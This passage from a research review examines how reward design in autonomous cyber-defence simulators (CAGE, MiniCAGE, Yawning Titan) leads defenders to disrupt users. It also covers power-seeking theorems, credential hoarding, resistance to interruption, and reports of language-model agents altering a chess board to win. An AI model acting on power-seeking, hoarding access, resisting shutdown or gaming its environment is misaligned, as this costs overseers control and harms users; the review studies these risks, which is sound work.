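| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10.4 steps | 4.7 steps |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 20.4 steps | 8.0 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 52.0 steps | 23.3 steps |

A defender should usually wait longer before restoring in the operational zone than in headquarters, even though the operational zone's penalties are much larger, because the ratio between the two penalties matters more than their size. In headquarters, the penalty for the attacker's disruption is three times the penalty for a user's failed work, so restoring soon becomes worthwhile. In the operational zone, the two penalties are equal. Both rise from 1 to 10 when the mission begins, which changes the calculation only by making the fixed 1-point penalty less important. A defender that restores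 more readily in headquarters than in a mission zone may simply be following these ratios.

The calculation assumes that Restore always works, that the attacker does no damage while Restore is running, that no other machine depends on the one being restored, and that future points are worth as much as present ones. It also assumes that the attacker does not return. If attackers regain machines in the operational zone about every eight steps, a restoration that needs 10.4 steps to offset its penalty will never offset it.

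It also leaves out the attacker's ability to degrade a machine, which makes users' work fail more often. If half of a user's attempts failed for this reason, with p at 0.5 and q at 0.25, leaving the machine alone in the operational zone would lose the defender 5 points per step instead of 2.5. The break-even time would fall to 5.2 steps there and 3.5 steps in headquarters.

The defender usually does not know whether an intruder is present. If it assigns probability c to there being one, the break-even time becomes T/c. With 100 steps of the mission left and the same values of p and q, restoring beats doing nothing once c exceeds about 10 per cent in the operational zone, or about 5 per cent in headquarters.

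Like the 13 per cent threshold in the phishing example, these figures assume that the defender cannot check for an intruder. In CAGE 4, it can analyse the machine first, which takes two steps and incurs no penalty. If analysis were always accurate, analysing first would give the attacker two more steps when the suspicion was right and avoid an unnecessary restoration when it was wrong. With the same values, it would be the better choice whenever c was below 84 per cent in the operational zone or 70 per cent in headquarters.

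So the CAGE 4 reward does not by itself favour restoring machines before analysing them, though practical conditions weaken this conclusion somewhat. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) points out that monitoring and analysis both produce false positives and false negatives. A defender may also have to look after 16 machines in one zone, and it cannot help the others while it analyses one.

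### Cutting off the contractor network

The attacker's permanent foothold is in the contractor network, so blocking the connection to it is an obvious defence. The CAGE Challenge tutorial *Control Traffic Between Zones* calls blocking "a risky move for blue" because the defender loses points when users cannot reach a service. It adds that phishing can still, in rare cases, let the attacker into a blocked zone.

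How much a defender loses depends on which zone's penalty applies to a failed connection, and TTCP does not state this outright. TTCP writes in its documentation that green agents in mission-critical zones generate higher penalties. This suggests that the penalty comes from the zone of the user who tries to connect, but it could come from the zone of the server the user wants to reach.

When a block stops traffic both ways, the total penalty is often the same under either rule. Suppose one user in headquarters fails to reach the contractor network and one contractor fails to reach headquarters. Under either rule, one failure is penalised at the headquarters rate and the other at the contractor rate. The table gives the total for one failure in each direction.

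| Zone that blocks the contractor network | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted A | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Restricted B | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Operational A or B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros occur because users only attempt connections that the current communication policy allows. During mission A, for example, Restricted Zone A may connect only to headquarters, so users there don't try to reach the contractors.

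Suppose a connection fails once in each direction every ten steps. In Phase 1, headquarters would have to prevent one 3-point disruption every 5 steps to justify the block. During either mission, preventing one every 30 steps would be enough. The policy still permits the connection during the missions, but the penalty for breaking it is lower.

These priorities are odd for the scenario. TTCP explains that the base controls its drones through the contractor network, but the reward does not penalise the contractors' failed work during the missions. A defender that learned to cut the contractors off whenever a mission began would be responding correctly to the reward, but it might also cut the base's link to its own drones.

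The defender's observation shows which connections are blocked and which should be blocked under the policy. But the game penalises only the user failures that result from departing from the policy, not the departure itself. This limits what a tester can conclude from a connection that stays blocked after an attack. In headquarters, reopening it during a mission avoids so little penalty that even a small perceived risk of another intrusion could outweigh the benefit.

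A block may not work in both directions. TTCP describes it as stopping traffic "to and from" a zone, but the action labels in CAGE Challenge's *Getting Started With CybORG* show an arrow only from the other zone into the defender's own. If a block stops only incoming traffic, the penalty for each contractor who fails to reach headquarters would be 5 points in Phase 1 and nothing afterwards if the user's zone sets it, but 1 point in every phase if the server's zone does.

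### Where the four tendencies could appear

The table brings together the actions that could express each tendency.

| Tendency | CAGE 2 | CAGE 3 | CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Restoring a clean host, or one that Remove could have cleared. Costs 1 point. Earns nothing on a clean host; on a compromised one, saves 0.1 per step, or 1 for a server. | Blocking a healthy drone. Costs 1 point per message lost. Earns nothing unless it stops a later infection. | Restoring or blocking without grounds. Costs users' failed work or connections, plus 1 point per Restore. Earns up to 10 points for each disruption it happens to prevent. |
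| Deception of anyone but the attacker | No action available. Decoys are free and mislead only the attacker. | False 16-bit message to other drones. No charge, and no reward for the lie itself. | False 8-bit message to another defender. No charge, and no private gain because defenders share one reward. |
| Resource grabbing | No clear case. The defender can already act on every host. | RetakeControl on a healthy drone. Costs bandwidth. Earns nothing. | Keeping a connection closed after the attack. Costs from 0 to 8 points for one failure each way between the contractor network and another zone. May prevent a new intrusion. |
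| Resistance to interruption | No operator to resist. | No operator to resist. RetakeControl reverses an eviction by malware. | No operator to resist. |

Aggression is the only tendency that a defender can clearly show in all three games, and the only one that could earn it much reward. In the other rows, the defender mostly either lacks the relevant action or gains nothing by taking it.

In practice, the messages give a defender little opportunity to deceive. In CAGE 3, letting a defender choose its own 16-bit message by adding each possible message as an action would raise the number of actions from 56 to 65,592. When Hicks and colleagues added messages to their standard learned defender, they fixed the content instead, so that each drone broadcast the action it had chosen. In CAGE 4, the messages are all zeros unless the developer supplies something else, so a defender trained with that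 default cannot use them to lie.

Even if a defender could write its own messages, the shared reward in CAGE 4 would give it little reason to mislead other defenders. If a false report leads another defender to restore a clean machine, the sender loses the same points as everyone else. Lying could benefit the sender only if it improved the team's score, for example by prompting a cautious defender to respond sooner. A game in which each defender earned points only for its own zone would be a much better test of whether defenders learn to deceive each other.

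The limits on attacking other systems are even stricter. The tutorial lists 80 actions for the defender of Restricted Zone A. Sixty-four analyse, clean or restore a machine in that zone or place a decoy on it, and the other sixteen open or close the zone's connections with eight other zones. Only the attacking (red) agents have the actions needed to break into a machine, and the defender cannot act on machines outside its own zone, so it cannot retaliate against the attacker's base in the contractor network.

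CAGE 4 has no operator or off-switch, so no one can order the defender to stop. In the official evaluation each game ends after 500 steps, and the defender cannot extend it. To test how a defender responds to interruption, a researcher would have to add a stop button to the simulator, show the stop order in the defender's observation, provide at least one action that could prevent or undo it, and decide how many points the defender loses while it is stopped. The defender would also need earlier experience with the button, because otherwise it would have no reason to treat the order as anything but noise.

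## How reward design affects needless disruption

The break-even times for CAGE 4 apply to a defender that has learned to maximize its reward perfectly. Real defenders learn imperfectly, so experiments are needed to measure how much the reward values affect disruption. Three research groups have varied the reward or adjusted the trained policy, but they all used scripted attackers, so their results are only indirect evidence about attackers that learn.

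### Dense and sparse rewards

A dense reward scores the defender on almost every step, usually by adding up penalties for compromised machines and for the defender's own actions. A sparse reward gives points only when a chosen condition holds, such as the network being free of intruders. Designers like dense rewards because they give feedback even to an unskilled defender, which speeds up training.

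A dense reward that penalises both intrusions and responses also fixes an exchange rate between them:

steps of compromise equal to one restoration = penalty for Restore / penalty per step for a compromised machine

The CAGE 2 reward penalizes restoring an ordinary host as much as leaving an intruder on it for ten steps, and restoring a server as much as leaving an intruder on it for one. The designer has in effect chosen how bad it is to take away someone's machine compared with leaving an intruder on it. A sparse reward that depends only on intruders also involves this choice, because it doesn't penalize restorations and so in effect gives users' time no value.

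Designers rarely explain the reward values they choose. Bates and colleagues reproduce part of the standard reward for Yawning Titan, a simulator that reduces a network to a graph of connected machines. The defender loses 10 points for isolating a machine, 8 for adding a decoy and 1 for restoring a machine, and gains 0.5 for doing nothing. It loses nothing for compromised machines until they make up more than 30 per cent of the network. The penalty for adding a decoy is therefore eight times the penalty for restoring a machine, while CAGE 2 has no penalty for decoys.

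### Five rewards in two simulators

Bates and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by training defenders on five different rewards. In their version of Yawning Titan, the attacker moves along a chain of 2 to 50 machines. It attacks on 90 per cent of steps, and its attacks never fail. They also used MiniCAGE, a fast rewrite of CAGE 2, with an attacker that has prior knowledge of the shortest route to the operational server.

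| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-network (sparse) | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user zone |
| Worst-case (sparse) | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Combined (sparse) | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Per-machine (dense) | −1 for each compromised machine | Not used |
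| Complex (dense) | As per-machine, plus −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy and −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

They trained 25 defenders for each reward and setting, then ran 1,000 evaluation episodes of 100 steps. Totals from different rewards are not comparable, so they scored every defender by the number of compromised machines:

score for a step = max(machines compromised during the step, machines compromised at its end)

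Suppose an attacker compromises a third machine and the defender restores one before the step ends. The simulator's usual record shows two compromised machines, but the corrected score is max(3, 2) = 3. A tester who measures disruption from the usual record could class a restoration as needless when it had just removed an intruder.

In Yawning Titan, the sparse rewards for a clean network worked much better than the others. Averaged over all network sizes, 2.7 machines were compromised per step under the clean-network reward and 2.0 under the combined one, compared with 6.3 and 6.2 under the two dense rewards and 10.3 under the worst-case reward. On the 50-machine network, when the attacker moved first in each step, all 25 defenders trained with the clean-network reward reached the best possible score, while none trained with a dense reward did.

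They reached it by restoring a machine on every one of the 100 steps. The attacker does nothing on a tenth of the steps, so about ten restorations per episode removed nothing. When Bates and colleagues let the defender move first, keeping the same reward and attacker script, it made 0.6 restorations per episode and placed 99 decoys. Whether the defender restored machines constantly or almost never therefore depended on the turn order, and real networks have no fixed turn order.

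Defenders trained on the complex reward restored machines less often when the attacker moved first, about 81 times per episode. This was probably due in part to a failure to learn, since they also left an average of 5.7 machines compromised, compared with 0.9 for the clean-network defenders.

### Fewer restorations, on different machines

The MiniCAGE results are more informative about users because that network has separate zones for office machines and servers. The table gives averages per 100-step episode.

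| | Clean-network reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restore on user machines | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restore on enterprise servers | 3.0 | 57.4 |
| Restore on the operational server | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| All three | 66.3 | 85.6 |
| Remove | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| Attacker's privileged access to user machines | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Attacker's privileged access to enterprise servers | 1.3 | 21.8 |
| Attacker's privileged access to the operational server | 0.3 | 8.1 |
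| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The standard defenders followed the exchange rate closely. They made 81 per cent of their restorations on servers and mostly left user machines alone. Bates and colleagues argue that this is shortsighted, because the attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach anything important. The clean-network defenders fought the attacker on the user machines and seldom let it get further.

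They also restored 22 per cent less often, although their reward had no penalty for restoring. They still made 66 restorations in 100 steps, which is a lot, though Bates and colleagues call this a sparing use of the action. The clean-network defenders restored user machines almost four times as often as the standard defenders did. If those restorations were spread evenly, each of the five user machines was restored every eight steps, too often for most people to work.

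Which defender disrupts more depends on how many people rely on a server. Let u be the harm from restoring a user machine and s the harm from restoring a server. Going by the counts in the table, the clean-network defenders do less harm in total if

62.9u + 3.4s < 16.3u + 69.3s

or roughly s > 0.71u. Restoring a shared server usually does more harm than restoring one person's laptop, so the clean-network defenders probably disrupt the organisation less overall while making life worse for the people at those five machines. MiniCAGE cannot settle the matter, because it does not simulate anyone's work.

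Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards yield lower-risk policies. They measure risk as the average score in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and the score counts only compromised machines. A defender could therefore have very low risk while causing a great deal of needless disruption, for example by restoring the whole network on every step.

Even by the paper's own definition, the conclusion holds in Yawning Titan but not in MiniCAGE. In the worst 5 per cent of MiniCAGE cases, the clean-network defenders averaged 3.1 compromised machines and the standard defenders 2.0. Across all cases, the clean-network defenders did only slightly better, averaging 1.29 compromised machines against 1.41. The attacker also disrupted the operational server about nine times as often against the clean-network defenders, so an organisation that exists to run that server might reasonably prefer the standard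 ones.

The standard defenders also did better on the standard CAGE 2 score, losing an average of 99 points per episode compared with 137 for the clean-network defenders. Bates and colleagues attribute the gap to disruptions of the operational server. However, the penalty is 10 points per disruption, so the additional 0.25 disruptions per episode explain only 2.5 of the 38 points. Either the worst training runs had other heavy losses, or the action counts come from a different set of runs.

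Penalising only serious outages may fail to protect users. In MiniCAGE, the worst-case reward penalised only disruption of the operational server, yet defenders trained with it allowed 4.9 disruptions per episode, the most of any group. Bates and colleagues explain that a defender learns less from such a reward as it improves, because the penalised event becomes rarer. Disruptions also rose, from 0.28 to 2.6, when the same penalty was added to the clean-network reward. A penalty for each hospital-wide outage, for example, might fail in the same way unless the reward also covered the smaller interruptions that lead up to one.

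### Rewards written by a language model

Because experts struggle to choose these numbers, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used a language model to choose them in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They described a simulator called Cyberwheel to Claude Sonnet 4, gave it a reward written by experts, and prompted it to make the defender more "proactive". They then refined the prompt to get a second version of the reward in which decoys still lose the defender points. The defender could only place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

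| Action | Experts' reward | Proactive-v1 | Proactive-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, recurring −1 | −5, recurring −1 |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, recurring +2 | −5, recurring −0.5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, recurring −2 | −10 |

The experts' reward scores placing a decoy 20 points below doing nothing, while proactive-v1 scores it 25 points above, whether or not the decoy ever catches anyone. The researchers' sample prompt does not mention users or disruption, and the word "proactive" became a penalty for inaction. This penalty is fairly harmless when a defender can only place decoys. If it applied to a defender whose other options were Remove and Restore, that defender would score higher by restoring a clean machine than by leaving a quiet network alone, as long as the penalty for Restore was smaller than the penalty for inaction.

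Mukherjee and colleagues also had the model write rewards for "aggressive" and "stealthy" attackers. The attacker followed the same script in every case, so the labels changed only how many points the defender lost when the attacker succeeded. Before the attacker's first success, proactive-v1 spent 39.5 per cent of its steps placing decoys under the aggressive label and 35.1 per cent under the stealthy one. Proactive-v2 showed the opposite pattern, with 22.4 per cent under the aggressive label and 34.2 per cent under the stealthy one. Changing the penalty affected the defender's behaviour, but a designer could not easily have predicted the direction.

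More decoys did not mean better defence. The researchers measured how many steps the attacker needed before its first damaging act, and reported the number exceeded in 95 per cent of 50 test episodes. Against the attacker labelled stealthy, this was 18 steps for proactive-v2 and 13 for both proactive-v1 and the experts' version. Against the attacker labelled aggressive, it was 15 for proactive-v2, 12 for proactive-v1 and 10 for the experts' version. Against the attacker with the original reward, the experts' version did best, with 15 steps compared with 11 for both proactive versions. Each figure depends on only two or three of the 50 episodes, so small differences mean little. Proactive-v1, which had the strongest incentive to act, never had the highest figure.

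### What submitted defenders did

The published evidence from the CAGE 4 competition is mostly about scores, though the competition could in principle show how rewards shape behaviour across many independent teams. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues present the challenge in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) as a test of whether teams of learning defenders are robust and scalable. There seems to be no published comparison of how often the submitted defenders restored clean machines or cut off users.

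A defender's score does not show how much needless disruption it caused. Under the CAGE 4 penalties, if the user of a headquarters machine tries to work on half of all steps, a defender loses an average of 3.5 points each time it restores that machine. A defender that restores it needlessly 60 times therefore loses 210 points, the same as one that lets the attacker carry out 70 disruptions in headquarters.

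The nearest evidence comes from defenders that researchers trained for their own studies, such as the heavy restorers that Silva measured. *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (2025) compares several training algorithms in CAGE 4 and examines the resulting policies for gaps between their behaviour and practical defence. The closest work on submitted entries is *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which analyses two open-source defenders from an earlier competition, CAGE 2. Behavioural measures like these could also be used to test defenders before deployment.

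### Adjusting a defender after training

An operator's priorities can change in the middle of an incident, and retraining takes time. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore leave the trained policy alone and blend it with another policy that favours one of three objectives: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping services running). The probability of each action is

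π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

Here a is an action, o is the defender's current observation, π_RL is the trained policy, and π_align is the policy that favours the chosen objective. The operator sets α between 0 and 1. For example, if α is 0.5, and π_RL restores the database server with probability 0.02 while π_align does so with probability 0.40, the blended policy restores it with probability 0.21.

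π_align gives each action a probability based on a score for how much the action helps the objective on the current step. The probability is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance between the action's score and the best attainable score, so the actions closest to the best score are the most likely.

The method was tested in a version of CAGE 2 with three extra servers, for authentication, databases and a website's front end. The ordinary reward did not count these servers, so a defender trained on it had no incentive to protect them. Confidentiality depended on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and front-end servers, and availability on all three.

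When the objective was availability and the attacker targeted the three servers, the trained policy alone lost 588 points per episode, compared with 1,947 at α = 0.5 and 5,492 at α = 1. A weighted measure of the attacker's damage to the servers fell from 0.61 with the trained policy alone to 0.15 at α = 0.5 and 0.09 at α = 1. The half-and-half blend therefore achieved most of the reduction in damage with only 28 per cent of the extra loss incurred at α = 1.

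Mujtaba and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that sets α to 1 whenever one of the relevant servers is under successful attack and to 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained other defenders with a bonus for actions that helped the objective. The table shows points lost per episode when the objective was availability. Larger networks had longer episodes, so the losses are comparable only within a row.

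| Machines | Monitoring only | Ordinary reward | Adaptive blend | Bonus in training | Share of steps on which the bonus-trained defender helped availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,199 | 588 | 1,842 | 1,146 | 89% |
| 31 | 5,483 | 1,054 | 5,353 | 2,513 | 87% |
| 46 | 8,343 | 2,102 | 11,206 | 2,974 | 6% |
| 61 | 9,248 | 2,358 | 17,074 | 2,938 | 0% |

The bonus worked well on the small network but failed on the large ones. The researchers suspect that the signal became too diluted as the number of actions grew. A penalty for disrupting users could weaken in the same way, so testing it on a small network does not show that it will restrain a defender on a large one.

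The adaptive blend chose helpful actions on about 52 per cent of steps at every network size, which is the researchers' main argument for it. But on the two largest networks it lost more points than a defender that only monitored, probably because it kept returning to the availability servers (the largest network has 12) while the attacker took over other machines. With confidentiality as the objective, it lost 4,332 points on the largest network, less than half the loss from monitoring alone. The method's usefulness depends heavily on which objective the operator picks.

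These experiments also define "availability" narrowly. A defender earns points for preventing or repairing the attacker's damage but loses none for outages it causes itself. It could keep customers off the front-end server by restoring it repeatedly and still score well. The results show that an operator can redirect a defender's attention, but not that blending reduces needless disruption.

An operator could try to reduce needless disruption by replacing π_align with a policy that avoids interrupting users. The formula limits how well this would work, since an action's probability cannot fall below (1 − α) times its original value. At α = 0.5, a defender that restores machines on 80 per cent of steps would still restore them on at least 40 per cent in the same situations. A firm cap on restorations would need a separate rule that blocks the action.

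### Three causes of disruption

When a defender keeps interrupting people, the cause may be a correct trade-off, a wrong exchange rate or a flaw in the simulator.

If the trade-off is correct, the restorations prevent more harm than they cause, and the operator agrees with the values in the reward. Users still lose work, but the disruption is not needless. The operator can check this by redoing the break-even calculation with the organisation's own estimates of what an outage and an intrusion would cost.

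If the relative sizes of the penalties don't match the operator's priorities, the defender learns behaviour that earns reward but isn't what the operator wants. Changing the penalties and retraining should then change the behaviour. The effect can be large. In MiniCAGE, the share of restorations on user machines was 19 per cent under the standard reward and 95 per cent under the clean-network reward.

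A flaw in the simulator can also teach a defender to disrupt systems needlessly, even if every penalty is right. Experts consulted by Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained in a flawed simulator may excel there but behave unpredictably elsewhere. Two of the faults that Emerson and colleagues found in CAGE 2 could have opposite effects. One hides intrusions on certain hosts from the defender, which may learn to restore those hosts just in case. The other prevents an exploit from triggering the penalty, so the defender may learn to ignore the intrusion. To find out whether a fault is responsible, a researcher can correct it and retrain the defender with the same reward.

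MiniCAGE is convenient for this because it runs up to about 1,000 times faster than the original. Emerson and colleagues checked it by playing three simple defenders against two scripted attackers in both simulators, for 500 episodes per pair, and the total rewards matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the simulators are alike for simple strategies, but weaker evidence for trained defenders, which may find faults that a simple script never triggers.

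A learning opponent would affect these causes differently. If the exchange rate and the simulator are both right, a stronger attacker may justify more restorations, and the defender would be correct to make them. If the exchange rate is wrong, each additional restoration adds to the error:

uncounted harm = number of restorations × (true harm of each − penalty for each)

Suppose each restoration does 8 points of harm but the reward function deducts only 1, leaving 7 uncounted. A defender that makes 50 restorations then does 350 points of uncounted harm. If a better attacker causes it to make 80, the uncounted harm rises to 560, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

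Zero-sum training would also tend to hide this mistake. The attacker's reward mirrors the defender's, so it undervalues users' lost work by the same amount, and the attacker has little reason to learn to set off false alarms. A real intruder who wanted to shut down an office would have good reason to provoke the defender into doing it. The adaptive blend has a similar weakness. On the 16-machine network, with availability as the objective, it lost 1,254 more points than the ordinary defender when the attacker targeted the three servers, and about as many points as the ordinary defender when the attacker went elsewhere. A learning attacker could discover that touching one of those servers draws the defender away from everything else.

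A learning attacker would probably do the most damage by exploiting simulator flaws. A scripted attacker reaches a blind spot only when its script leads there, while a learning attacker can return to it whenever that helps it. The defender's best response might then be to restore the affected hosts constantly, and it would carry that habit to a real network without the blind spot. Researchers could test this now because MiniCAGE can train both attackers and defenders. They would train defenders against scripted and learning attackers, with and without the observation fault, and count restorations of clean machines in all four cases. If the learning attacker raised the count much more when the fault was present, the flaw would be the main problem. If it raised the count equally in both versions, the next step would be to vary the exchange rate.

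## Aggression and resource grabbing

When the penalty for a disruptive response is too low, a stronger attacker adds to the harm by making the defender respond more often. It can also make the low penalty harmful where it previously had no effect. Suppose a defender can disable user accounts before an attacker steals them. It loses 20 points for each stolen account and 1 for each account it disables, so it scores higher by disabling any account with more than a 5 per cent chance of theft. If locking a user out actually does 8 points of harm, the threshold should be 40 per cent. Against an attacker that steals 2 per cent of accounts, the defender leaves accounts open under either threshold. If the attacker learns to steal 20 per cent, the defender scores highest by disabling every account, although leaving them open would do less harm overall.

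Competition also reinforces actions that earn no reward themselves, such as weakening a rival or denying it something useful, if they lead to more reward later. A defender is supposed to weaken the attacker, but it may learn to do so by disabling or taking over things that other people need.

### Competing for apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this mechanism in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* with Gathering, a simple two-player video game. Each apple a player collects is worth 1 point, and apples grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, which earns no points for hitting a rival, but a player hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. Both players were small neural networks that learned at the same time, over 40 million steps.

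The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed away, then measured how often players fired. Players fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. A rough estimate shows why:

gain from removing the rival = N(a − b) − kb

N is the number of steps the rival is away, a is the number of apples per step a player collects alone, b is the number it collects when sharing, and k is the number of steps it spends aiming. Suppose aiming takes 5 steps and the field grows one apple every five steps, so a is 0.2 and, if two players share equally, b is 0.1. Removing the rival for 25 steps then gains 25 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.1 = 2 apples, while removing it for 5 steps gains nothing. If apples grow faster than two players can pick them, a equals b and firing only wastes time. In the experiments, players did not learn to attack when apples were very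 plentiful.

Players whose discount factor was closer to 1 attacked more readily, probably because the extra apples arrive some time after the shot. Larger networks also attacked more, and Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that aiming at a rival is harder than picking up apples. A defender with a small network may therefore seem peaceful partly because it cannot learn a complicated attack.

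Both players were learning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of the rival's learning. Going by the estimate, the rival's presence seems to matter more than its learning, because removing a scripted player that took half the apples would be just as worthwhile.

### Locking away the ramps

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) shows more clearly what a learning opponent adds. In its hide-and-seek experiments, one to three hiders faced one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. On each step, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Players could lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. For the first 96 of the 240 steps, the seekers could not move and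 nobody earned points.

At first the players simply ran and chased. Each side then found ways to beat the other's latest strategy.

| Games played | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders | Build shelters from locked boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
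| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

Locking the ramps clearly denied the seekers something useful. The hiders did it while nobody could earn points, and it helped them only when the seekers started looking for them. It harmed no one else, because only the seekers wanted the ramps. On a company network, the equivalent might be a remote-access tool that both intruders and support staff use. A defender could learn to disable the tool to keep it from intruders, unless the training game also included support staff and penalised disruption to their work.

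Riding the boxes exploited a quirk of the simulator, which let players move themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, and the seekers took about 270 million more games to find a way around it. A defender that seems to have settled into safe habits may therefore change them if training continues against an attacker that is still learning.

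One variant resembles network defence more closely. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, and lost 3 points for each piece the seekers took. While the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food instead.

The hiders also lost points for going near the outer walls after the preparation period. When the researchers removed this penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in half as much training. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders still learned to trap the seekers, but they took twice as long and did it by pushing them with a long box while staying near the centre themselves.

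Trapping seekers worked well in this game because the hiders always knew who the seekers were. A network defender often cannot tell an intruder from an employee. If it trains in a simulator that makes the distinction too easy, it may learn to lock out suspects without learning how much harm it does when it locks out an employee.

### Newer contests between language models

Researchers still use the Gathering game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies it to policies written by language models and scores the players on group outcomes as well as individual reward. In other recent work, agents compete for computing power or approval, which is closer to the conditions a language-model defender would work in.

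*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "competitive resource overreach" as requests that each serve one agent's own task but together exceed what is available. In its test, five agents share a server, and each requests between 2 and 8 units of computing power per round. The server can overload even if no agent requests more than its task needs. A tester who sees several defenders exhaust a shared resource should compare each defender's request with what its task needs before concluding that any of them is grabbing resources.

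Competition can also change a language model's behaviour without training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told debating models that the loser would be removed from the platform. The models boasted and used inflammatory language more often than in an ordinary debate, and adding a fair judge reduced this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a report in which language-model agents playing a strong chess program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. These results come from prompts, so a study of competitive training has to use the same prompt for every defender it compares. Otherwise, researchers could attribute aggression to the training when it came from a prompt that describes the attacker as a deadly rival.

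### Why many goals favour keeping options

Gathering and hide-and-seek both reward players for weakening a rival. A more general argument is that agents with many different goals would benefit from keeping options and resources, even if they have no rival. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this. They define an agent's power in state s as

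POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from that state, and R(s) is the reward for being there now. The average is over many possible reward functions, so power measures how well the agent can achieve a wide range of goals from that state. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state for good, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, because it can pick the better one. With ten such states, its power is 10/11.

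Under the theorems' conditions, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" is counted over all the ways of rearranging a reward function's values among the states. For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off, on in state A, or on in state B, and the rewards for these are 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Being switched off is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four.

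The proof assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a decision problem with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. It also assumes that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Real defenders learn imperfectly and see only part of the network. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such cases, and a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. In the original paper, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense.

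Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximises its actual reward, so what it would do under swapped rewards is weak evidence of how it will behave. He also shows that the number of reward functions favouring an option depends on how one defines the states. If the single "off" state is replaced by a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering the network, even though a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same.

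This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict a particular defender's behaviour, especially since a tester can usually examine the defender's reward directly. But Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. A defender could do serious harm with only a few administrator passwords. Thorstad also finds it unsurprising that agents would try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals.

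*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Within a single company's network, an account that controls every machine comes close to that kind of power.

### From a fixed menu to a command line

The option-keeping argument has little force for a CAGE defender, because none of its actions gives it new ones to choose from, and most are easy to reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always move back and forth between two states in one step, their power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. A CAGE 4 defender can block or reopen a zone in one step, so if γ is 0.99, keeping the zone closed would change the defender's power by at most 1 per cent of the reward range. This estimate is only approximate, because the attacker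 and users act in the meantime, but it suggests that a CAGE defender has little to gain from hoarding control. Losing machines to the attacker does reduce the defender's options, so the argument is mainly a reason to expect it to try to keep the attacker out, which is its job.

A defender that can run commands and obtain credentials is different. Each new password lets it do more without taking anything away, and if it gives the password up, it may need an operator's help to get it back. Whether it gains by keeping the password still depends on the reward. Let q be the chance that it will need the password again, b the points it would save by already having it, and h the penalty for holding it. Keeping the password raises its score if

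qb > h

If the reward has no penalty for holding access, any chance of needing a password again is enough reason for the defender to keep it. An attacker that keeps returning raises that chance, q, so competition could encourage the defender to hoard passwords. But if the attacker can steal passwords from the defender, each one the defender holds is also a risk. A defender trained against such an attacker might learn to hold fewer, though no CAGE game can test this.

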